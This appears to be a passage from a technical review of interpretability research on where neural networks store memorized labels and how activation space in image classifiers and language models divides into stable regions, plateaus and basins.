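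In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) tested this by intervening on the weights of image classifiers they had trained with 10% of the labels wrong. They ran three experiments on individual layers or groups of layers.

1. They measured how much each example contributed to the weight updates. The mislabelled 10% contributed about as much as the other 90% combined, and no layer stood out.
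2. They replaced one layer's final weights with weights saved earlier in training. For the last layers this had little effect on the mislabelled images, even when the saved weights came from before the network had learned those images.
3. They reset one layer to its starting weights, froze the rest and retrained the layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, the network still gave nearly all the mislabelled images their memorized wrong labels.

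The retraining result means that the other layers already contained enough information to reproduce the wrong labels. Maini and colleagues note that failing to recover accuracy on the mislabelled images would not show that the other layers lacked this information, because the retrained layer may have found a different solution.

They then switched off units one at a time, starting with those most important for a given image. In convolutional layers, a unit here means a whole channel, the output of one filter across the image. Changing the prediction required switching off an average of 5.1 units for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. The important units were spread over many layers, to a similar degree for both kinds of image.

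The team also reserved some units for individual training examples. Switching these units off in a network trained on CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy on mislabelled training images from 99.3% to 3.1%, while test accuracy rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. So training can confine most memorization to chosen units, although this doesn't show that ordinary training does this.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. Baldock's method finds the layer where a wrong label becomes detectable, while retraining tests whether any single layer is essential. If many layers each shift an image's representation slightly towards its wrong label, the label may become detectable only near the end, even though no single layer is essential. And if the last two layers each hold enough information, resetting either one would change little, so the retraining test can't rule out that the last few layers are essential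 as a group.

*Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) reports that the layers of text classifiers gradually move mislabelled examples towards their assigned class. When this happens depends on the task, and deeper layers matter more in tasks on which the model generalises better.

*Reason to Rote* (2025) gives a clearer example from models trained on addition with some wrong answers. On the problems with wrong answers, the models partly computed the correct sum, then replaced it with the memorized answer. Decoding the second layer's activations with the model's output layer gave the correct sum about 50% of the time and the memorized answer about 10% of the time. By the third layer, it gave the correct sum about 0% of the time and the memorized answer about 100% of the time.

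A complicated boundary at the second layer could therefore come from exceptions stored later, even though that layer held a structured feature.

A network trained on fully random labels can still learn structured features. The survey by Wei and colleagues describes "benign memorization", in which a network fits random labels on images that are randomly altered during training, for example by cropping. After training, its inner activations can be better for classifying images by their true labels than they were before.

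### The same outputs from different insides

Parts of a network can also differ in ways that don't involve memorization. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) proposes that ordinary training tends to produce a "fractured entangled representation", in which several separate mechanisms handle a single concept and things that should vary independently are mixed together. The ideal opposite is a "unified factored representation", in which each concept has one mechanism and separate things can be controlled separately.

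Their main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. A small network produces each picture by computing every pixel's colour from its position. The picture therefore shows the network's output for every possible input, and we can draw each hidden unit's activation as a picture too.

Kumar and colleagues took a Picbreeder network that drew a skull and used ordinary gradient descent to train another network of the same design to draw the same image. The two skulls look identical. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers and persists, and different units correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the copy, most units have irregular patterns, and the symmetry appears only at the output. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network could open the skull's mouth, while similar changes in the copy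 distorted the image.

One objection is that the copy's features might look orderly along directions that mix several units. Kumar and colleagues tried another set of directions and also changed many weights at once, and the disorder remained. The evidence for large language models is weaker because it is mostly about behaviour. For instance, GPT-3 added up pencils and pens correctly but failed with chickens and ducks, an error that GPT-4 did not make.

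The two skull networks give the same outputs, so any measure of boundaries in input space must score them equally. The distinction between memorized and structured features also doesn't describe how they differ. Both networks learned the whole picture, so there are no new examples on which either could fail, and a fractured feature may still help produce thousands of pixels on one side of the skull.

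*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) shows that networks with similar representations, meaning they preserve the same information about the input, can support the same tasks, but good performance on one task doesn't guarantee similar representations. Braun and colleagues had already shown how much representations can vary among networks that solve the same task.

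The organization can still matter once training continues. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, compared trained networks that computed |x| with a hand-built one based on

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

They retrained each network on positive inputs only, gradually lowering the slope from 1 to 0.25 and raising it again, for 20 rounds. They then tested it on negative inputs. The hand-built network preserved the original function much better. Its advantage disappeared when the new target was a sawtooth, which doesn't fit the symmetry. The hand-built network also forgot more when the slope changed in one jump.

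*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a small second network compresses the main network's internal responses, and the main network is trained to make them easier to compress. The idea resembles the one behind non-negative factorization, but it is used as a training goal instead of a test. On division modulo 97, the best version cut the median time to grokking from 98,000 steps to 8,000. This supports a link between regular internal responses and generalization, though the extra training goal may have helped for other reasons. Sheppard and colleagues say better measures of fracture are still needed.

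Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe one candidate measure in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*. They alter one weight at a time and use a vision-language model to check whether the picture still shows its subject, such as a skull. The score is the share of weights for which it does. This score peaked at a different network depth for each picture. A weight that does nothing would also count towards the score, so a high score does not necessarily mean that the network has organized its features well.

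### Boundary measures for single features

No published study appears to have measured fragmentation, boundary curvature or linear-region density for individual features and tested whether these measures distinguish memorized features from structured ones.

A few papers come close to measuring the complexity of decision boundaries inside layers. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) draws the lines along which hidden units switch in two networks trained to recognize an ellipse. Both networks were about 99% accurate, but their lines had different positions and angles. The paper's comparison doesn't score the complexity of either set of lines. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) defines a concept's "fragmentation score" as the share of cases in which a direction that represents the concept in one setting fails to transfer to another, rather than as a count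 of patches.

The nearest match may be a 2026 paper by Xu. According to Sheppard and colleagues, it applies total variation to activations in networks that generate images. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. For a map with only two values, it measures roughly the length of the border between the two regions, much like boundary volume for a single unit.

Extending this to other networks requires measuring a ReLU unit's on/off boundary from at least two layers back, because the boundary is always flat in the activation space of the layer just before it. Even there, complexity could be misleading. One unit in the third layer of the tent-map network A switches four times, while each of B's units switches at most once, although B is closer to a lookup table.

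Maini and colleagues switched off units to find the ones that keep a mislabelled image classified under its wrong label. A more direct test could start with these units. If memorized features have more complex boundaries, these units should have more complex on/off boundaries in input space than other units in the same layer.

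## Slices through the activations of language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. A language model instead predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Researchers have also drawn slices through the hidden layers of language models and found large regions of nearly constant output, with sharp borders that appear only with training.

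### The residual stream

Most language models are transformers. At every position in the text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it:

new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output.

Attention brings in information from earlier positions. The MLP, or feed-forward part, is a small network of ordinary units that processes each position separately. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a typical model, with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers at each position. After the last layer, each token in the vocabulary gets a score, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream. Only the last position has access to the whole text, so researchers usually take their slices there.

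To evaluate a point on a slice, researchers run the model on a text, replace the last position's residual stream after some layer with that point, and run the remaining layers. This is called activation patching. In an image classifier, the output of the remaining layers depends only on the activation that goes in, but in a transformer, later attention layers also draw on the earlier positions. A slice therefore shows how the model responds in one context, and the same point can produce a different output after a different text.

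### Linear regions as units of description

Many researchers describe a model's representations as directions in activation space, with one direction per concept and the distance along it giving the concept's strength. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) argued that directions alone leave out the effect of the nonlinear units, and proposed describing networks by their linear regions, which it called polytopes. Two neighbouring regions differ in the state of a single unit, so the network usually computes nearly the same function in both. A group of neighbouring regions could then correspond to one meaning.

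If this is right, region boundaries should be denser between inputs with different meanings. Black and colleagues tested the idea on InceptionV1, an image classifier. For pairs of images, they recorded which units were on from a chosen layer to the output, and calculated

density = number of units in different states / distance between the two activations.

They divided by the distance because images of different classes usually have activations further apart, and a longer path crosses more boundaries anyway.

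In the trained network, the density was lower between images of the same class than between images of different classes. The difference was small but very unlikely to be due to chance (t = −14.7), and it grew towards the output. In an untrained network, the density was no lower within classes than between them. The calculation misses any unit that switches on and off again between the two images. Along the path from one image to the other, the density was highest in the middle, where the predicted class changed most, though the team describes this trend as relatively weak.

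Black and colleagues also expected that scaling an activation up or down would change the predicted class where the activation crossed a dense band of boundaries, but they found less support for this prediction. Scaling down did lead to such a band, about halfway to the origin. Scaling up changed the class in many places where boundaries were sparse.

Black and colleagues also grouped tokens by the on/off patterns the tokens produced in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. They found groups with a recognizable theme, such as decimal points in numbers or spans of time. But grouping tokens by their raw activations also worked, and directions extracted from the model's fourth layer mostly had a single meaning, so these experiments aren't evidence for regions over directions. The researchers write that they are not sure the extra complication is worth it.

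Other researchers objected that a random network also divides its activation space into linear regions, so the regions alone are not evidence of learned structure. The comparison with an untrained network weakens this objection, because the boundaries aligned with the classes only after training.

A further objection is specific to transformers, which rescale the stream to a standard size before each attention or MLP step, usually with LayerNorm. Doubling every number in the stream therefore hardly changes what the next step receives, which favours representing concepts by directions. The two descriptions can also coincide. If every unit's boundary passes through the origin, each linear region is a cone, so a point moving straight away from the origin stays in its region.

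### Stable regions between prompts

A linear region is defined by the network's units, whether or not crossing its border affects the output. Later work measured changes in the output instead. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, rotated the residual stream activation at the last position of ten-token texts, near the start of GPT-2 Small, while keeping the vector's length fixed. When they rotated a real activation in a random direction, the predicted probabilities barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, but when they started from a random vector with similar statistics, the probabilities changed immediately. They call the flat stretch around a real activation an activation plateau.

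Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, mapped the space between plateaus. They used five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, from the OLMo and Qwen2 families. For two prompts with activations A and B after the first layer, they patched in

A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, and measured how far the final layer's output had moved from its starting point. If the remaining network were linear, the output would have moved halfway when α reached 0.5.

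One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". In the smallest Qwen2 model, the output hardly changed at first, then changed sharply, then hardly changed again. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions, meaning parts of activation space where small changes barely alter the output.

They repeated the measurement with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. In OLMo models with random weights, the typical curve was close to a straight line. The jump became steeper with training and was steeper in larger models. In these pairs, the activation from the second passage was put into the context of the first, so the output at the end of the path isn't quite what the second passage would normally produce.

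The team also drew planes through three activations in OLMo-7B, extending a little beyond the triangle between them. They coloured each point by how close its output was to the output at each of the three activations. With random weights, the colours blended smoothly. During training, patches of solid colour formed and the borders between them sharpened. In some planes, existing patches seemed to be splitting, so the steeper average curves might reflect more regions as well as sharper borders.

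Stable regions appear to be far larger than linear regions. In Qwen2-0.5B, the team counted how many MLP gates, which control how much signal each unit passes on, had opposite signs at the two ends of a path. Hundreds or thousands of gates switched sign along paths that seemed to cross only one border between stable regions. These counts are underestimates because they cover only the last layer and miss gates that switch twice. The objection that Gamba and colleagues raised to region counts in image classifiers therefore applies here too.

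### Where the sharp borders come from

In 2025, researchers studied where these borders arise in GPT-2 Large. They patched one layer with activations interpolated between two texts that differed only in the last token, and recorded the residual stream after every later layer. With each layer, the flat stretches became flatter and the jump steeper. The effect depended mostly on the number of layers between the patched layer and the measured one, though early layers contributed somewhat more than late ones.

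A simple function shows how small effects can add up in this way. Suppose that a layer moves a point at position t on the path to

f(t) = 3t² − 2t³.

This function leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 where they are and pushes every other point slightly towards the nearer end. A point at 0.4 moves to about 0.35 after one layer, 0.28 after two and 0.03 after five. The slope at the midpoint is 1.5 for one layer and 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, for five, so the stacked layers produce a sharp border even though each layer's own border is gradual.

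To find out which part of each layer produced the plateaus, the experimenters replaced the MLP outputs with their averages over the whole path. The plateaus disappeared. Doing the same to the attention outputs changed little, although attention could in principle have produced plateaus, because the weights it gives to earlier positions level off near 0 and 1.

The plateaus were almost unchanged in a version of GPT-2 Large retrained to work without LayerNorm. This doesn't completely rule out a role for LayerNorm in the original model, since other parts may have taken over its function during retraining.

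The experimenters also counted how many MLP units switched at each step along the path, relative to the size of the step. In most layers, this density rose moderately at the border between two plateaus, and it did not rise for a pair of texts without plateaus. In image classifiers, too, unit boundaries gather along the decision boundary late in training. Linear regions are therefore somewhat related to stable regions, although most unit boundaries do not lie on the borders between stable regions.

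The reason models develop plateaus is less clear. Heimersheim and Mendel proposed that plateaus are a form of error correction. A model may represent more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap and each feature adds a little noise to the others. A unit that responds only above a threshold can remove this noise.

A commenter on their report argued that a simpler explanation is enough. A model that usually predicts well must give similar outputs for inputs that differ only slightly, so there will be plateaus around real activations whether or not features overlap. Heimersheim answered that this explains why plateaus are useful but not how a model produces them. The experiments on GPT-2 Large suggest that the MLPs produce the plateaus, but they don't show whether the MLPs are correcting errors caused by overlapping features.

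### Sharp borders and learned distinctions

The most important result for the diagnostic claim is that sharp borders appear with learning. After "was very", Qwen2-0.5B's most likely next word was "quiet", and after "was in" it was "a". The border between these prompts separates contexts that need different kinds of continuation, a distinction that helps with many new sentences. A sharp border can therefore mark a structured feature, so sharpness alone is not evidence of memorization. A memorized passage might also have a sharp border around it, so telling the two apart requires knowing what the border separates.

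Janiak and colleagues suggest that prompts with similar meanings share a stable region. When one prompt ended in "a cloud of mist" and the other in "a cloud of dust", the output moved at a nearly constant rate along the path. But they scaled every curve to end at 1, so the curves don't show the total change in output. Random networks also gave nearly straight curves, so a curve with this shape could come from two prompts in one stable region or from a model without stable regions.

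The illustrative comparison also uses three hand-picked "similar" pairs and three "dissimilar" ones. One of the "similar" pairs ended in "pages of" and "pages in", which hardly seem closer in meaning than some of the "dissimilar" endings. Janiak and colleagues report that a larger analysis of prompt pairs supported the link with meaning.

In the larger Qwen2 models, the difference between similar and dissimilar pairs was smaller. Janiak and colleagues suggest that more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts. If so, a better model could have more borders because it has learned finer distinctions, the opposite of what the diagnostic claim predicts.

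They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Google's Gemma models, and they didn't explain why. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, later measured plateaus in Gemma-2-9B. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because the later paper used a different method and the earlier one doesn't specify which Gemma model was the exception.

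No published work appears to have counted stable regions. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence about region size is indirect, and they propose estimating the number of regions and how it changes with training and scale. A count would need a rule for when two outputs differ enough to belong to separate regions. Colouring each point by its most likely next token would provide such a rule and make the count comparable with fragmentation in image classifiers. But it would also draw borders where two tokens with nearly equal probabilities swap rank and the output hardly changes.

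### The shape of a stable region

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured how far a plateau extends in different directions. They rotated activations near the start of six models and noted the angle at which the change in the output passed a threshold. For each model, they compared directions that separate texts differing in one respect, such as wealth or gender, with mixtures of two such directions.

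To describe the border, let x and y be the amounts of movement along the two directions when the output passes the threshold. Each is divided by the amount needed when moving along that direction alone. The border then fits a curve of the form

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1.

If p is 2, the curve is part of a circle, and a mixture of the two directions reaches the border at the same distance as either direction alone. If p is larger, the curve bulges towards a square, and the mixture reaches it further out.

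In Gemma-2-9B, the median p was 2.30 for the directions based on meaning and close to 2 for random directions. Directions that other methods had identified as likely features fell in between. The value for the meaning-based directions fell steadily towards 2 as the researchers turned them towards random ones. In all six models, the value for the meaning-based directions was above 2.

The effect is consistent but small. For an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the formula gives a border that is further away by a factor of

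2^(1/2 − 1/p),

which is about 1.05 when p is 2.3. The border of a stable region is therefore only slightly closer along directions that correspond to a meaning than along mixtures of them.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim see this as evidence for error correction that protects individual features. They also consider other explanations, including that the model returns activations to a lower-dimensional surface where real activations lie. Preliminary searches for the directions with the highest p found some that did not behave like features. So even if features tend to have a high p, a high p is not enough to identify a feature or show whether it is memorized.

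### Borders between natural activations

A path between two real activations passes through points that no text may produce, as slices in image classifiers do. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, tested whether the borders have anything to do with real text. They moved around circles centred on the origin,

point at angle θ = |x| · (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ),

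where x is an activation, x̂ is the same activation scaled to length one, and u is a direction at right angles to it. Then they measured how fast the output of several layers moved as θ changed. A stretch of low speed, which they call a basin, plays much the same role as a stable region.

On circles through two natural activations, each activation lay in its own basin, with a barrier of high speed in between. Two artificial activations usually shared one basin. The researchers made the artificial activations either by drawing them from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the natural ones, or by shuffling the values of each coordinate among natural activations.

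In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, barrier height distinguished natural pairs from artificial ones with a score between 0.938 and 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The borders are therefore closely tied to the activations that text produces, even if the points along them are not.

Some basins correspond to general distinctions. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions, refusals and helpful answers lay in different basins along one direction. When the researchers moved only the first token of the answer to "Why is the sky blue?" into the refusal basin, the model refused. In Llama 3.1 8B, English, Chinese and Greek text each had its own basin, and English had the largest.

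To test whether the basins affect what a model does, Finlayson and colleagues pushed activations from English text towards Chinese. When every push had the same strength, tuned in advance, the most likely next token was Chinese 74.8% of the time on general web text. Choosing the strength separately for each activation, so that the activation landed in the middle of the neighbouring basin, raised this to 77.9%. The best possible choice of strength gave 82.4%. On Wikipedia text, using the basins instead of a fixed strength raised the figure only from 68.1% to 69.1%. The basins therefore help predict the effect of an intervention, but a well-chosen fixed strength works nearly as well.

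Finlayson and colleagues expect a more complicated picture for very similar activations, such as those for the same token in slightly different contexts. This comparison is the most relevant to memorization, where the question is whether a border separates a memorized sentence from a close paraphrase.

### Describing activation space by regions

In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) returned to the idea of describing a model by regions, but defined the regions by where activations cluster. They fitted a mixture of thousands of bell-shaped clouds to 100 million activations from each chosen layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Each cloud has a centre μ and ten directions of variation, the columns of a matrix W. An activation x in the cloud is then approximately

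x ≈ μ + Wz,

where the ten numbers in z give its position relative to the centre.

Some regions were broad and covered a theme, such as film genres. Others were narrow and centred on one token, such as "National", where directions within the region separated sports leagues from government committees. Narrow regions were more common in Gemma, and broad ones were more common in Llama. Related meanings often spanned several regions. In a sample of 670 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours.

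Shafran and colleagues compared their regional method with sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a sum of directions drawn from a large fixed set. They measured what share of each breakdown people or a language model could relate to the text. The share averaged 96% for the regional method and 29% for the autoencoders. The real gap may be smaller, because the two tests used different criteria and the regional method splits an activation into only two parts.

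The positions of activations within a region also mattered. When the researchers edited Gemma's activations to change its answers to multiple-choice questions, they succeeded 80% of the time using both the centres and the directions inside the regions, but only 39% using the centres alone. A map that records only which region each activation belongs to can therefore leave out information that the model uses.

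Counting these regions doesn't give the missing count of stable regions, because the researchers chose the number of clouds, between about 1,000 and 32,000. When they used more clouds, a larger share were narrow. A narrow region isn't necessarily a memorized feature, since a region for one common word can help with every new sentence that contains it. The method fits the density of the activations without measuring the output, so the model's predictions don't necessarily change at the border between two clouds.

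### Memorized and novel text

No published study appears to have compared slices through the activations of memorized and novel text. The closest experiment is by Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*. They prompted models from six families with 32 tokens from each model's training data, and counted a passage as memorized if the model reproduced the next 32 tokens exactly and as unmemorized if it got none of them right.

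They then added random noise to the residual stream after the first layer and compared each later layer with the same layer in a run without noise. The two runs differed most in the early layers and became more alike in later ones, as expected if the model corrects errors. The recovery was weaker for memorized passages. The strongest noise was half as large as the typical activation, which turns an activation by about 27 degrees. That is less than the 40 degrees at which the plateaus in GPT-2 Small ended, though the models differ.

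One interpretation is that memorized passages have smaller or less flat stable regions around them, which would give the diagnostic claim some support, but the comparison has several weaknesses. The unmemorized passages also came from the training data, so they weren't novel to the model. In most of the families, much of the memorized text was code or other highly structured material, which noise may affect differently for reasons unrelated to memorization. Random noise also measures only the model's average sensitivity, not where the borders lie or how many there are.

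*Learned or Memorized?* (2026) describes a similar contrast when the text itself is altered. GPT-4o abruptly lost its ability to complete a well-known Shakespeare poem after small random changes to the prompt, while its performance on a BBC article too recent to be in its training data declined gradually. This comparison does include novel text, but changing even one token can move an activation far, so an abrupt failure doesn't show that the original activation was close to a border.

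A direct test could be to train two copies of a model that differ only in whether they saw a set of passages repeatedly. The passages would be of the same type and similarly predictable. Comparing planes through the activations for these passages in both copies would show whether memorization adds borders, moves them closer or leaves them unchanged.
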